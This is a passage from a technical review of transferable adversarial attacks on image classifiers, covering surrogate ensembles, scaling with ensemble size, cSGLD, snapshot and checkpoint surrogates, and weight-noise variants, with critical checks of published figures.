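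The theory behind the second device is weaker than the bound above. It relies on an inequality that bounds the distance to the members' best points by the negative of the dot products between the members' gradients. This can't hold everywhere, because the distance would have to be zero whenever the gradients were perpendicular. It does hold where the gradients sum to zero, as they would at an unconstrained optimum of the average.

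The main experiment's surrogate combined four normally trained ResNets with two networks trained to withstand attacks, one of them a transformer. Chen and colleagues altered 1,000 images with a budget of 16/255 and tested them on 31 targets. Encouraging the gradients to agree raised the success rate against a vision transformer by nearly 30 percentage points over MI-FGSM with plain logit averaging. They explain that, under averaging, the other surrogates outweigh the one that resembles the target. The search for flat regions helped whether or not any surrogate resembled the target. Each step of the full attack takes twice the computation of an MI-FGSM step, but the attack still outperformed MI-FGSM with half as many steps.

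### How the success rate grows with the number of networks

These experiments mix architectures, so they cannot separate the benefit of more networks from the benefit of different architectures. Gubri and colleagues separated the two by attacking a ResNet-50 with one to fifteen other ResNet-50s, all trained independently for 130 epochs on ImageNet. They used I-FGSM with an L-infinity budget of 4/255.

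| Networks in the surrogate | Transfer success rate | Pictures that fail to transfer | Gain per doubling since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.8% | 42.2% | |
| 2 | 74.3% | 25.7% | 16.5 points |
| 5 | 92.8% | 7.2% | 14.0 points |
| 15 | 98.3% | 1.7% | 3.5 points |

The attack always used 50 gradients in total, so each network in the largest surrogate supplied only three or four. The improvement therefore came from spreading the same number of gradients over more networks, which fits the explanation that the attack overfits to a single surrogate. Five networks gave most of the gain. Going from five to fifteen added only 5.5 points to the success rate, but that removed about three quarters of the remaining failures.

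The starting point of this curve is less certain than its shape. In another experiment by the same researchers, with the same kind of attack, budget and target, a single ResNet-50 trained for 135 epochs reached only 47.8%. Single surrogates of the same design can evidently differ by several points, so the gain from adding a second network depends partly on how good the first one is.

Each extra network adds a full training run, so Gubri and colleagues use this kind of curve to evaluate surrogates that take less compute to train. Their metric, T-DEE, is the number of independently trained networks an ensemble would need to match a surrogate's success rate.

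A much larger experiment covers the harder case of targeted attacks. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, collected 64 ready-trained classifiers of many designs, from AlexNet to vision transformers. They drew random ensembles of 1 to 64 and altered 100 pictures with a budget of 8/255 so that the target would call each one a cat, a car, a ship, a deer or a bird. The seven targets had architectures unlike those of the surrogates. The attack combined the common weakness method with random changes to the picture's frequency spectrum and ran for 40 steps. The results followed

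$$\text{success rate} = \alpha \log T + C$$

where $T$ is the number of surrogates. Every doubling adds the same number of points, so going from 32 to 64 networks helps as much as going from one to two. The slope $\alpha$ depended on the target's architecture, while $C$ also varied with the label the attack aimed for and with its settings. Small ensembles gave erratic results because a lot depended on which networks the draw happened to include.

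A success rate cannot exceed 100%, so the law must fail for large enough ensembles. The fitted lines stop at 64 networks, the largest ensemble in the experiment, and do not show where that happens. If a target went from 10% with one surrogate to 70% with 64, for instance, each doubling would add 10 points and the line would reach 100% at 512. The ResNet-50 figures give a better idea of what happens near 100%, since the gain per doubling held up fairly well to five networks and then fell to a quarter of its earlier size. Saturation probably depends more on how close the success rate is to 100% than on the number of networks, so an easy target saturates with fewer networks.

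The scaling experiment also does not separate the effect of using more models from the effect of using more varied ones. A larger random draw from 64 designs is more likely to include one that behaves like the target, and according to Chen and colleagues, a single such surrogate can make a large difference. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention* (2025) has the same limitation. It compared surrogate ensembles of four, six and eight networks on nine vision transformers and eight convolutional networks. The average success rate rose each time the ensemble grew, for every attack tested, but the added networks included new architectures.

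Enlarging the ensemble helps only if the attack can make use of the extra networks. In the scaling study, Liu and colleagues found that under plain MI-FGSM the average gradient shrank towards zero as the ensemble grew to 30 networks, and progress stalled. The small gradient alone would not explain the stall, because MI-FGSM rescales every gradient and then uses only the sign. The networks' gradients probably have so little in common that their average contains almost no direction that works on all of them. Methods that reduce the variance between gradients, or reward agreement between them, avoided the stall.

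The study's theory supports the general trend but not the fitted law. If surrogates and targets were independent draws from one distribution, the attacker's shortfall in loss from using $T$ surrogates instead of all possible ones would shrink in proportion to $1/T$. With the cross-entropy loss and $D$ pixel values, the shortfall would be about $D/(2T)$. For a 224-by-224 colour image and 64 surrogates, this is 1,176, whereas guessing evenly among 1,000 labels has a loss of only 6.9. An ensemble of 64 is evidently far too small for the approximation to apply. Liu and colleagues say that downloaded networks are not independent draws, and they treat the theorem only as a sign that the attack converges.

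### Vulnerability, diversity and a numerical test

*Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) offers a more detailed theory of why ensembles help. It treats the networks as training examples for the perturbation. A perturbation optimised on more networks should work better on a new network, just as a model trained on more examples does better on new ones.

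Let $f(\theta;x)$ be the output of a network with weights $\theta$ for the altered picture $x$, and let $\ell$ be its loss. The average loss over all the networks that the target could be is $L_P(x) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\,\ell(f(\theta;x),y)$, which the attacker wants to raise but can only estimate from the $N$ networks in the surrogate. If $x^*$ is the best altered picture within the budget, the transferability error of any other altered picture is

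$$\mathrm{TE}(x) = L_P(x^*) - L_P(x)$$

A value of zero means that no other perturbation would do better on average. For two classes with labels $+1$ and $-1$ and the squared loss $(f-y)^2$, the error splits up in the same way as the well-known division of prediction error into bias and variance. Writing $\bar f(x)$ for the average output,

$$\mathrm{TE}(x) = L_P(x^*) - \underbrace{\big(\bar f(x)-y\big)^2}_{\text{vulnerability}} - \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_\theta\, f(\theta;x)}_{\text{diversity}}$$

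Vulnerability is the loss of the averaged network, and diversity is how much the networks disagree about the altered picture. Both terms have a minus sign, so Yao and colleagues advise attackers to choose ensemble members that are both strong and diverse. They warn, however, that maximising both isn't feasible.

Their second result is an upper bound on the error. It needs a measure of how easily an attack can overfit to the surrogate:

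$$\mathcal{R}_N = \mathbb{E}_\sigma \Big[\sup_{x,\,y} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sigma_i\, \ell\big(f(\theta_i;x),y\big)\Big]$$

Each $\sigma_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$, decided by a coin toss. The measure is high if, for a typical series of tosses, some picture has a high loss on the members that drew $+1$ and a low loss on the others. An attack could then exploit the quirks of almost any group of members. For a simple network with $l$ layers, $\mathcal{R}_N$ is at most $(\sqrt{2l\ln 2}+1)BW/\sqrt{N}$, where $B$ limits the size of the picture and $W$ is the product of the largest weight sizes in each layer. With probability at least $1-\delta$, and for a loss between 0 and $\beta$, the transferability error then satisfies

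$$\mathrm{TE} \;\le\; 4\mathcal{R}_N + \sqrt{\frac{18\,\gamma\,\beta^2}{N}\,\ln\frac{2^{2+1/\gamma}\,H^{1/\alpha}}{\delta}}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha-1},\quad \alpha>1$$

$H$ measures how much the members' weights depend on one another and equals 1 if they are independent. The bound therefore tightens as members are added, as their weights become less dependent on one another, and as the members become simpler, with smaller weights. Yao and colleagues recommend simpler members only where overfitting is a problem. Independence favours the deep ensemble, because its training runs share no source of randomness.

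The bound indicates the direction of the effect, but it is too loose to predict a success rate. Because the loss lies between 0 and $\beta$, the transferability error cannot exceed $\beta$. Even with independent members, the most favourable choice of $\alpha$ and 95% confidence, the square-root term alone is greater than $\beta$ when the surrogate has fewer than 92 members. The bound therefore gives no guarantee for ensembles of five or fifteen members, although the measured gains at those sizes are large.

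Yao and colleagues trained 54 small networks using six designs, three fully connected and three convolutional. They trained each design with every combination of three kinds of image transformation and three strengths of weight decay. The data were handwritten digits, small pictures of clothing, and CIFAR-10. The target was a ResNet-18, and the attack was MI-FGSM with 20 steps. The success rate and the loss rose together during the attack, while the variance was about a tenth of the loss and showed no consistent trend.

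They then enlarged the surrogate to as many as 18 members, and the success rate rose on all three datasets. On CIFAR-10 the diversity term sometimes fell as the success rate rose, and it was about 100 times smaller than the vulnerability term. They added members in a fixed order, fully connected networks first and then convolutional ones. The later members were therefore more like the ResNet-18, which is also convolutional, and this similarity may explain part of the rise. In these experiments, diversity as Yao and colleagues define it contributes very little to transfer compared with vulnerability.

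A small example suggests that this kind of diversity may not be desirable in the first place. Suppose that the true label is $+1$, so that a network is fooled when its output is negative, and that there are only two possible targets. Compare two perturbations:

| Outputs of the two targets | Mean output | Vulnerability | Diversity | Average loss | Targets fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 and −0.2 | −0.2 | 1.44 | 0 | 1.44 | 2 of 2 |
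| −1.4 and 1.0 | −0.2 | 1.44 | 1.44 | 2.88 | 1 of 2 |

The vulnerability is the same in both rows. The second perturbation has more diversity and hence a lower transferability error, but it fools only half as many targets. The squared loss keeps increasing as the attack pushes an already wrong network further from the correct answer, and the variance term measures this extra loss. The decomposition is algebraically correct, but its "error" can fall while the transfer success rate also falls.

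Whether an attack has this problem depends on what it averages. If the outputs are margins, converted into probabilities by $1/(1+e^{-m})$, averaging the logarithmic losses also favours the second perturbation, with an average loss of 0.97 against 0.80 for the first. Averaging the logits gives both perturbations the same score. Averaging the probabilities slightly favours the first, which gives the true label an average probability of 0.45, against 0.46 for the second.

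The advice to choose diverse members also doesn't follow directly from the decomposition. The variance in the decomposition is taken over the networks that the target could be, which the attacker doesn't choose. Diverse surrogates help because a perturbation that has to work on many dissimilar networks cannot rely on the quirks of any one of them. If it succeeds, the networks are all wrong about the altered picture, and their outputs may disagree very little.

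## Can one training run replace an ensemble, and how much compute does it save?

Five independently trained ResNet-50s give an attacker most of the benefit of a larger ensemble, but training them on ImageNet takes 650 epochs. In each run, most of the epochs go into getting from random weights to a good solution, and the surrogate includes only the final network. Gubri and colleagues therefore tried to collect many useful networks from a single run. They used cyclical stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (cSGLD), a method from *Cyclical Stochastic Gradient MCMC for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2019) for drawing approximate samples from the weight posterior.

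### How cSGLD collects its networks

Langevin dynamics is SGD with extra random noise. Write $J$ for the training loss including weight decay, $N$ for the number of training pictures and $\eta_k$ for the learning rate at step $k$. One update is then

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta_k \nabla \hat J(\theta_k) + \sqrt{\frac{2\eta_k}{N}}\;\xi_k, \qquad \xi_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

where the hat means that the gradient comes from a random batch. The gradient term moves the weights towards a lower loss, and the noise term moves them in a random direction. The noise is small. With ImageNet's 1.28 million training pictures and a learning rate of 0.001, it typically moves each weight by about 0.00004 per step.

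The random batches also add noise, which has the wrong size and shape for sampling the posterior. But its variance per step is proportional to $\eta^2$, while that of the deliberate noise is proportional to $\eta$. At a low enough learning rate, the deliberate noise therefore dominates, and the weights come closer to being posterior samples. For a single weight, the two variances are equal at the learning rate where plain SGD has the same spread as the posterior in the analysis by Mandt and colleagues.

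A low learning rate creates a different problem, because the weights then hardly move and the sampler stays in one mode. cSGLD gets around this by raising and lowering the learning rate in cycles of $C$ steps:

$$\eta_k = \frac{\eta_0}{2}\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi\,(k \bmod C)}{C}\right)$$

The learning rate starts each cycle at $\eta_0$ and falls along half a cosine wave to almost zero. Each cycle has two stages:

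1. **Exploration.** The learning rate is high and there is no added noise. Large steps take the weights to a region where the loss is low. The attacker throws these early weights away.
2. **Sampling.** In the last few epochs the learning rate is low and the noise is switched on. The attacker saves a copy of the weights at the end of every epoch.

Then the learning rate jumps back to $\eta_0$. The steps are now large enough to carry the weights out of the mode they had settled in, so the next cycle can end in a different one. The weights are not reset, so each new cycle starts with a network that has already learned a good deal, which is presumably why a cycle can be so much shorter than a full training run. The drawback is that, unlike the members of a deep ensemble, networks from successive cycles are not independent draws.

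On ImageNet, Gubri and colleagues ran five cycles of 45 epochs, 225 epochs in all, with a starting learning rate of 0.1. By the formula above, the learning rate has fallen to about 0.001 when the sampling stage begins, three epochs before the end of the cycle. They saved three copies per cycle, for a total of 15 networks. These runs also used momentum, which the update above leaves out. On CIFAR-10, they ran six cycles of 50 epochs and saved five copies per cycle, for a total of 30 networks. Adding the noise takes almost no computation, about 0.015% of an epoch for a ResNet-50.

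The attack then takes the $S$ saved networks in shuffled order, one per step:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\Big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_s(x_t;\,\theta_{t \bmod S}),\, y)\big)\Big)$$

This is I-FGSM except that the weights change from step to step, so the compute needed for the attack doesn't grow with the number of samples. A 50-step attack would leave any networks beyond the fiftieth unused.

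### How well it works when the attacker knows the architecture

In the main ImageNet test, the target was a ResNet-50 from an outside source, and the surrogates were also ResNet-50s. The adversarial perturbations had a maximum L-infinity norm of 4/255 or a maximum L2 norm of 3.

| Attack | Norm | One network, 130 epochs | cSGLD, 225 epochs | T-DEE | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | L-infinity | 57.8% | 90.8% | 4.34 | 2.51 |
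| I-FGSM | L2 | 65.0% | 94.4% | 4.91 | 2.84 |
| MI-FGSM | L-infinity | 63.7% | 93.6% | 4.38 | 2.53 |
| MI-FGSM | L2 | 61.1% | 93.4% | 4.69 | 2.71 |
| PGD | L-infinity | 53.8% | 88.8% | 4.42 | 2.56 |
| PGD | L2 | 57.5% | 91.8% | 5.00 | 2.89 |
| FGSM | L-infinity | 44.6% | 67.2% | 5.98 | 3.46 |
| FGSM | L2 | 37.4% | 58.9% | 5.81 | 3.35 |

cSGLD trained for 95 epochs longer in the first two columns of success rates, so comparing them is unfair. Two independent networks, which took 260 epochs, are a closer match. With I-FGSM, cSGLD beat them by 16.5 percentage points under the L-infinity norm and 14.0 points under L2. In a separate experiment by the same researchers, both methods trained for 135 epochs. Under the L-infinity norm, one network reached a success rate of 47.8%, and three cSGLD cycles reached 78.7%.

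To calculate the Transferability-Deep Ensemble Equivalent (T-DEE), Gubri and colleagues measured ensembles of 1 to 15 networks and interpolated linearly between sizes. A T-DEE of 4.34 therefore means that an ensemble of four networks did worse than cSGLD and an ensemble of five did better.

The cost ratio converts this into training compute. On ImageNet an independent network took 130 epochs and the whole cSGLD run took 225, so for I-FGSM under the L-infinity norm

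$$\text{cost ratio} = \frac{4.34 \times 130}{225} = 2.51$$

An ensemble with the same success rate would need about two and a half times as much training, the smallest ratio for any attack on any of the three datasets. This ratio assumes an ensemble of 4.34 networks. A real ensemble of five would need 2.89 times as much training and would have a slightly higher success rate.

The ratio depends on how long the independent networks train. If 90 epochs had been enough to make equally good surrogates, for example, the ratio would have been only 1.74. Gubri and colleagues used fifteen ResNet-50s that another research group had trained for ordinary accuracy, so nobody had looked for the shortest training schedule that would be enough for an attacker.

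A single training run doesn't replace a large ensemble. With fifteen independently trained networks, 1.7% of the adversarial images failed to transfer, compared with 9.2% for fifteen cSGLD samples. An attacker who wants to close that gap needs more training.

On CIFAR-10, an independent network and the full cSGLD run both took 300 epochs, so T-DEE equals the compute ratio. Under the L-infinity norm, it was 3.76 for I-FGSM, 3.74 for PGD and 2.88 for MI-FGSM. Under L2, cSGLD beat even fifteen networks with I-FGSM and PGD, but mostly because the independent networks often had gradients too small for the attack to use, which limited the ensemble whatever its size. The same problem inflates the L2 results on MNIST. The L-infinity ratios for the iterative attacks on MNIST were 2.79 to 3.42, in line with the other datasets.

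### The exaflop figures

Gubri and colleagues give two different figures for the saving, both in exaflops (billions of billions of arithmetic operations). In their abstract, they report that cSGLD reaches 94% success on ImageNet and cuts training computation from 11.6 to 2.4 exaflops. In their introduction, they compare 5.92 with 2.36 exaflops. Gubri repeats both pairs in his dissertation.

The second pair agrees with the cost ratios above, because $2.36 \times 2.51 = 5.92$. The first pair does not. The 94% success rate belongs to I-FGSM under the L2 norm, for which the cost ratio is 2.84. Some arithmetic with the paper's own numbers gives the ensemble's cost and also suggests where 11.6 came from:

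| Calculation | Exaflops |
|---|---|
| cSGLD, 225 epochs | 2.36 |
| One independent network, 130 epochs: 2.36 × 130 / 225 | 1.36 |
| 4.91 independent networks: 1.36 × 4.91 | 6.7 |
| 4.91 networks, if each cost as much as the whole cSGLD run: 2.36 × 4.91 | 11.6 |

The headline saving, a factor of 4.9, evidently comes from multiplying the compute of the cSGLD run by the number of networks, as if each network had trained for 225 epochs instead of 130. With the correct epoch count, compute falls from 6.7 to 2.4 exaflops, a factor of 2.8. The saving is still large, and the error doesn't affect the success rates or the other compute ratios.

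The absolute figures probably also leave out most of the computation in training. Training on a picture takes a forward pass, which computes the network's output, and a backward pass, which computes the gradient and needs roughly twice as many operations. Gubri and colleagues counted operations with a tool in the PyTorch software library and do not specify whether they included the backward pass. Dividing 2.36 exaflops by 225 epochs of 1.28 million pictures gives 8.2 billion operations per picture, which is about what a ResNet-50 needs for the forward pass alone if multiplications and additions count separately. The actual totals would then be around 7 exaflops for cSGLD and 20 for the ensemble. The ratio would stay the same because both totals would grow by the same factor.

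### What the restarts contribute

cSGLD gets new networks in two ways. A restart can lead to another mode, and the sampling stage collects several networks within each mode. Gubri tested how much each contributes on CIFAR-10.

To test the restarts, he extended the run to 18 cycles. The success rate rose markedly with the first five new modes and levelled off after eight cycles. To test the sampling within modes, he kept five cycles and trained ten separate surrogates, with one to ten samples per cycle. The success rate varied only from 91.0% to 93.0% under the L2 norm and from 91.75% to 93.5% under L-infinity, so a single network from each mode was nearly enough.

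Another result seems to contradict this. When the surrogate grew one network at a time, its success rate rose from 76.58% at the start of the first cycle to 81.56% at the start of the second. It then reached 87.20% by the end of the second cycle, even though all the networks added during that rise came from the same mode. Part of the explanation may be how often the attack uses each mode. With five networks from the first mode and one from the second, only a sixth of the steps use the second mode, but with five from each, half do. The later networks could therefore help by making the attack use the two modes more equally, without adding much that is new.

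If one network per mode is nearly enough, the noise may not matter. Snapshot ensembles, an older method that cSGLD builds on, use the same kind of cyclical learning rate without added noise and save one network at the end of each cycle. Gubri and colleagues also trained networks with this method and with three others that produce several networks from little more than one training run.

### Snapshots, fast geometric ensembles, SWAG and variational inference

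Fast geometric ensembling relies on mode connectivity, the finding that a path of low loss can connect two independently trained networks even though they sit in different low-loss regions. The method therefore starts from a trained network and uses very short cycles, with smaller learning rates, to collect different networks without leaving the low-loss region. SWAG also starts from a trained network, and fits a Gaussian to the weights reached during further training.

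Variational inference, the third method, fits a simple distribution to the posterior as closely as possible. Here that distribution was a Gaussian in which every weight is independent of the others. Training adjusts a mean and a variance for each weight, and the attacker then samples networks from the trained Gaussian.

| Method | Training on ImageNet | Training on CIFAR-10 | Modes |
|---|---|---|---|
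| cSGLD | Cycles of 45 epochs, 3 networks from each | Cycles of 50 epochs, 5 networks from each | Several |
| Snapshot ensemble | Cycles of 45 epochs, 1 network from each | Cycles of 40 epochs, 1 network from each | Several |
| Fast geometric ensemble | A trained network, then 2 epochs per network | 160 epochs, then 4 epochs per network | One region |
| SWAG | A trained network, then 10 epochs | 160 epochs, then 140 epochs | One region |
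| Variational inference | 130 epochs, then 45 epochs | 300 epochs, then 100 epochs | One region |

Gubri and colleagues gave most methods enough compute to train three independent networks on CIFAR-10 or two on ImageNet. SWAG and variational inference were exceptions. SWAG's training ends once it has fitted the Gaussian, and drawing another network takes only a forward pass over some or all of the training set. Variational inference produces a single distribution, so it has no series of growing surrogates to compare. They ran the attack only once for each method, so small differences between methods mean little.

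The methods ranked differently on the two datasets. On CIFAR-10, fast geometric ensembles beat both cSGLD and snapshot ensembles once training compute passed 0.30 petaflops, in a range that went up to about 1.4. SWAG was about level with cSGLD; under the L-infinity norm, SWAG reached 92.38% after 300 epochs and cSGLD 92.74%. On ImageNet, the methods that visit several modes did better. Fast geometric ensembles were not competitive with cSGLD, snapshot ensembles or deep ensembles. SWAG also fell behind cSGLD and snapshot ensembles, although it achieved a lot for ten extra epochs.

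Gubri and colleagues suggest that modes, or low-loss regions, are less well connected on larger datasets. If they are connected on CIFAR-10, a method can start from one network and still reach networks that make quite different mistakes. If they are more isolated on ImageNet, the method finds only networks similar to the one it started from, and it needs a restart or a new training run to reach more different ones.

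This explanation is plausible, but the training settings also differed. The learning rate of the fast geometric ensembles peaked at 0.005 on CIFAR-10 and 0.0001 on ImageNet, fifty times lower. SWAG's learning rate was ten times lower on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, and it collected weights for 10 epochs instead of 140. The ImageNet networks may have been too similar only because training had barely changed their weights. Separating the two explanations would require exploring around a trained ImageNet model at a much higher learning rate.

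Variational inference did worse than a deep ensemble trained with the same compute on CIFAR-10 under the L-infinity norm, but better on CIFAR-10 under L2 and on ImageNet. It took about a third more epochs than training one network on both datasets, so a difference in relative compute doesn't explain these results. The L2 result on CIFAR-10 may be partly due to the weak gradients of ordinary networks there, which the networks sampled by variational inference rarely had.

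On CIFAR-10, all of the methods that keep adding networks reached a point where adding more had no clear effect. This happened after six cSGLD cycles, seven snapshots or 35 fast geometric networks, which take 300, 280 and 300 epochs respectively, about as long as training one ordinary network. Gubri and colleagues suspect that the later networks are too correlated with the earlier ones, and suggest combining several separate runs.

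Gubri and colleagues group cSGLD with snapshot ensembles when discussing both datasets and claim no clear advantage for either method. The cyclical learning rate probably accounts for most of the benefit. An attacker who wants a simpler implementation could likely leave out cSGLD's Langevin noise and lose little.

### Could the attacker just change the attack instead?

Test-time techniques need no extra training, and the surrogate could be a network that someone else has put online. Gubri and colleagues compared plain cSGLD with a single network that used input diversity, the skip gradient method or ghost networks. They tested each technique with and without momentum, on five targets, under two norms and on two datasets, for a total of 120 comparisons. cSGLD and the single network were each trained for 135 epochs on ImageNet and 300 on CIFAR-10. Plain cSGLD did better in 105 of the 120 comparisons.

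Eight of the 15 exceptions are on CIFAR-10, and all eight involve VGG targets, whose design is unlike that of the surrogate, a 110-layer ResNet. Ghost networks beat cSGLD in six of these, and input diversity did in the other two. The remaining seven exceptions are on ImageNet. Four involve EfficientNet-B0, a compact network. Input diversity beat cSGLD in three of those four, and the skip gradient method with momentum did in the other. In the last three, input diversity with momentum beat cSGLD under the L-infinity norm, against ResNet-50, its close relative ResNeXt-50, and MNASNet, a network for mobile phones.

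Five of the ImageNet exceptions compare an attack with momentum to cSGLD without it. When cSGLD also uses momentum, four of the five disappear. The remaining one is input diversity against EfficientNet-B0, at 38.6% to 36.0%.

The count of 105 makes the test-time techniques look weaker than they are, because it ignores the size of the differences. The following success rates are for a ResNet-50 surrogate under the L-infinity norm:

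| Attack | ResNet-50 target: one network | ResNet-50 target: cSGLD | EfficientNet-B0 target: one network | EfficientNet-B0 target: cSGLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 47.8% | 78.7% | 12.8% | 31.1% |
| With input diversity | 76.6% | 90.0% | 32.6% | 53.5% |
| With the skip gradient method | 66.4% | 81.4% | 30.7% | 52.2% |
| With ghost networks | 67.0% | 87.3% | 17.7% | 37.2% |
| With momentum and input diversity | 82.5% | 94.0% | 38.6% | 60.9% |

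Against a ResNet-50, randomly resizing the picture (input diversity) added 28.7 points to the success rate of a single network, and switching to cSGLD added 30.9. Input diversity takes only a few lines of code, whereas cSGLD requires a new training run on ImageNet. cSGLD's advantage was greater against other networks, such as DenseNet-121, where it reached 61.5%, compared with 50.2% for a single network with input diversity.

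An attacker can also combine cSGLD with test-time techniques. Each technique did better on cSGLD than on one network in every case. When momentum was also used, the difference was 10.7 to 41.7 points on ImageNet and 3.8 to 56.2 on CIFAR-10. The best success rate in each setting came from a combination that included cSGLD.

Combining cSGLD with another technique doesn't always improve it. Under the L2 norm on ImageNet, the skip gradient method lowered cSGLD's success rate against ResNet-50, ResNeXt-50 and DenseNet-121 (from 71.5% to 66.2% for DenseNet-121), but raised it a lot against the two mobile networks. Momentum alone lowered cSGLD's success rate on all five ImageNet targets under L2 but raised it on all five under L-infinity. Input diversity improved cSGLD against every target under both norms, so it looks like the safest addition for an attacker who has no access to the target and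 can't tune these choices on it.

### Choosing checkpoints from an ordinary training run

cSGLD changes the training schedule in order to get a varied set of networks. An even simpler idea is to train one network as usual and keep copies, or checkpoints, from along the way. Li, He and colleagues, in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability with Checkpoints of a Single Model's Training* (2025), developed a rule for deciding which checkpoints to use. They assume that a network first learns patterns that any good classifier would need, and only later the peculiarities of its own training data and architecture. An attack on the later checkpoints would then exploit weaknesses that other networks don't share.

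Their measure of overfitting is the accuracy gap, the accuracy on the training pictures minus the accuracy on held-out pictures. Checkpoint $t$ with gap $g_t$ gets the weight

$$p_t = \frac{e^{-k g_t}}{\sum_{j} e^{-k g_j}}$$

with $k = 1$. The rule first drops every checkpoint whose held-out accuracy is below 60% of the final value, because a network that has barely learned anything has a small gap too. It ranks the others by weight and keeps the best until their weights add up to 98% of the total. On ImageNet about 40 of 100 checkpoints held nearly all of the weight. This implies that the gaps are in percentage points, since gaps written as fractions would give all the checkpoints similar weights. One extra point of gap then cuts a checkpoint's weight by 63%. The weights only decide which checkpoints to keep, and all of those count equally in the attack.

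Training takes one run of 100 epochs. Since the gap tends to grow during training, many of the chosen checkpoints probably come from the earlier epochs, so an attacker might be able to stop the run sooner and save some of this compute. The attack takes more compute than cSGLD's because it averages the gradients of all 40 checkpoints at each of ten steps, which makes 400 gradients per picture instead of 50. For 50,000 pictures, this is 20 million passes, about 16% of the 128 million in the training run.

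Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on ImageNet and attacked eight larger networks with a perturbation budget of 16/255. The comparison ensemble contained a ResNet-18, another convolutional network and two small vision transformers.

| Surrogate | Four convolutional targets, average | Four transformer targets, average |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of four architectures | 52.4% | 37.6% |
| ResNet-18 checkpoints, chosen by the rule | 89.1% | 33.3% |
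| ResNet-18 checkpoints, four at random per step | 82.1% | 26.8% |
| Checkpoints from a ResNet-18 and a small transformer | 91.1% | 61.8% |

The third row uses the same selected checkpoints but only four at a time, to save memory. This also matches the ensemble's number of gradients per step, and the checkpoints still did far better than the ensemble on convolutional targets. Against transformer targets, one convolutional training run could not replace an ensemble that included transformers. Two runs, one convolutional and one transformer, beat the ensemble on both types of target.

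The selection rule explains much of this. Two ways of picking checkpoints at random averaged 68.5% and 80.8% on the convolutional targets, compared with 89.1% for the rule. Adding the 40 checkpoints with the lowest weights made the attack worse.

The ensemble of four is a fairly weak baseline, because half of its members are transformers that contribute little against convolutional targets. A fairer test on CIFAR-10 used an ensemble of 40 networks, ten from each of four convolutional architectures. This ensemble reached 98.2% on average, and 40 checkpoints from a single ResNet-18 training run reached 99.9%. One training run therefore did slightly better than 40, but with such a large budget both results are too close to 100% to show much about their relative strength.

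The perturbation budget also rules out a comparison with the cSGLD results, which used perturbations a quarter as large. Li and colleagues did not test cSGLD or snapshot ensembles, so it is unclear whether ordinary checkpoints can match a cyclical schedule given the same compute. But their result fits poorly with the Bayesian explanation of cSGLD. If the best surrogate were the one most like a sample of possible targets, fully trained networks should make better surrogates than half-trained ones, because half-trained networks fit the training data less well than any network an owner would normally deploy.

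## Can variations of one trained model serve as a surrogate ensemble?

cSGLD and checkpoint selection both need a full training run that the attacker controls. An attacker can often download a trained network instead, and several methods turn that one network into many by changing its weights. This takes far less computation than training more networks. The drawback is that all the variants come from around one solution, whereas the target's training began from different random weights and probably ended in another mode.

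### Adding noise to the weights

The simplest method uses a new noisy copy of the network at every step of the attack. If $w_0$ are the trained weights, step $t$ of I-FGSM computes its gradient at

$$w_t = w_0 + e_t, \qquad e_t \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Gubri, Cordy and colleagues (2022), in *LGV*, tested this on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, with 50 steps and $\sigma = 0.005$. Under an L-infinity budget of 4/255, the noise raised the success rate against a separately trained ResNet-50 from 45.3% to 60.6%. Under an L2 budget of 3, the rate rose from 53.9% to 74.4%. All eight target architectures became easier to fool, though the success rate rose only a few points against Inception v3, which is quite unlike a ResNet.

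Adding noise directly to the pixel gradient did not help at any strength they tried. The two kinds of noise differ in their structure. For small changes in the weights,

$$\nabla_x L(x;\, w_0 + e) \approx \nabla_x L(x;\, w_0) + J e$$

where the matrix $J$ describes how the pixel gradient changes with each weight. Noise on the weights therefore gives the gradient a random component with covariance $\sigma^2 J J^\top$, which is largest in the directions that depend most on the exact weights. Noise on the pixels is equally strong in all directions. Both kinds average out to zero in this approximation, so the benefit must come from how the noise steers the search, or from curvature that the approximation leaves out.

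The noise also has to change during the attack to improve transfer. When Gubri and colleagues moved the weights in one random direction and used the resulting network for all 50 steps, none of the ten directions they tried improved transfer.

Only a narrow range of $\sigma$ improves the success rate. The best value is $\sigma = 0.005$. A ResNet-50 has 25.6 million weights, so a copy with this much noise lies about $0.005 \times \sqrt{25.6\text{ million}} \approx 25$ away from the original. With four times as much noise, $\sigma = 0.02$, the distance is about 100, and the network's loss on ordinary pictures rises by 6.67, to roughly the level of pure guessing.

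Adding noise to the weights needs no training, but it takes extra computation. A ResNet contains batch normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside the network using averages recorded during training. These averages no longer fit once the weights change. Gubri and colleagues updated them by running a tenth of the training set through each noisy copy. For 50 copies, this takes as many forward passes as five epochs.

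### SWAG: a Gaussian fitted to the training path

Uniform noise changes every weight by the same typical amount, although some weights matter much more than others. SWAG gets a better-shaped Gaussian from training itself. It runs SGD for some time after the network has reached a low loss and records $T$ snapshots of the weights along the way. The mean of the Gaussian is the average of the snapshots:

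$$\theta_{\text{SWA}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\theta_t$$

A full covariance matrix for a ResNet-50 would have more than $10^{14}$ entries, so SWAG approximates it with two parts that need much less memory. The diagonal part holds the variance of each weight over the snapshots. The low-rank part uses the last $K$ snapshots and records how the weights moved together, through the deviations $d_k$ of these snapshots from the running average:

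$$\Sigma_{\text{diag}} = \mathrm{diag}\Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\theta_t^2 - \theta_{\text{SWA}}^2\Big), \qquad \Sigma_{\text{low-rank}} = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K} d_k d_k^\top$$

The covariance is half the sum of a diagonal part and a low-rank part. Suppose two weights always moved up and down together during training. Their correlation is 0 in the diagonal part and 1 in the low-rank part. If the two parts have equal variances, the correlation in the combined covariance is 0.5.

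To draw a network, SWAG takes a vector $z_1$ of random numbers with one entry per weight and a short vector $z_2$ with $K$ entries, all from a standard bell curve, and computes

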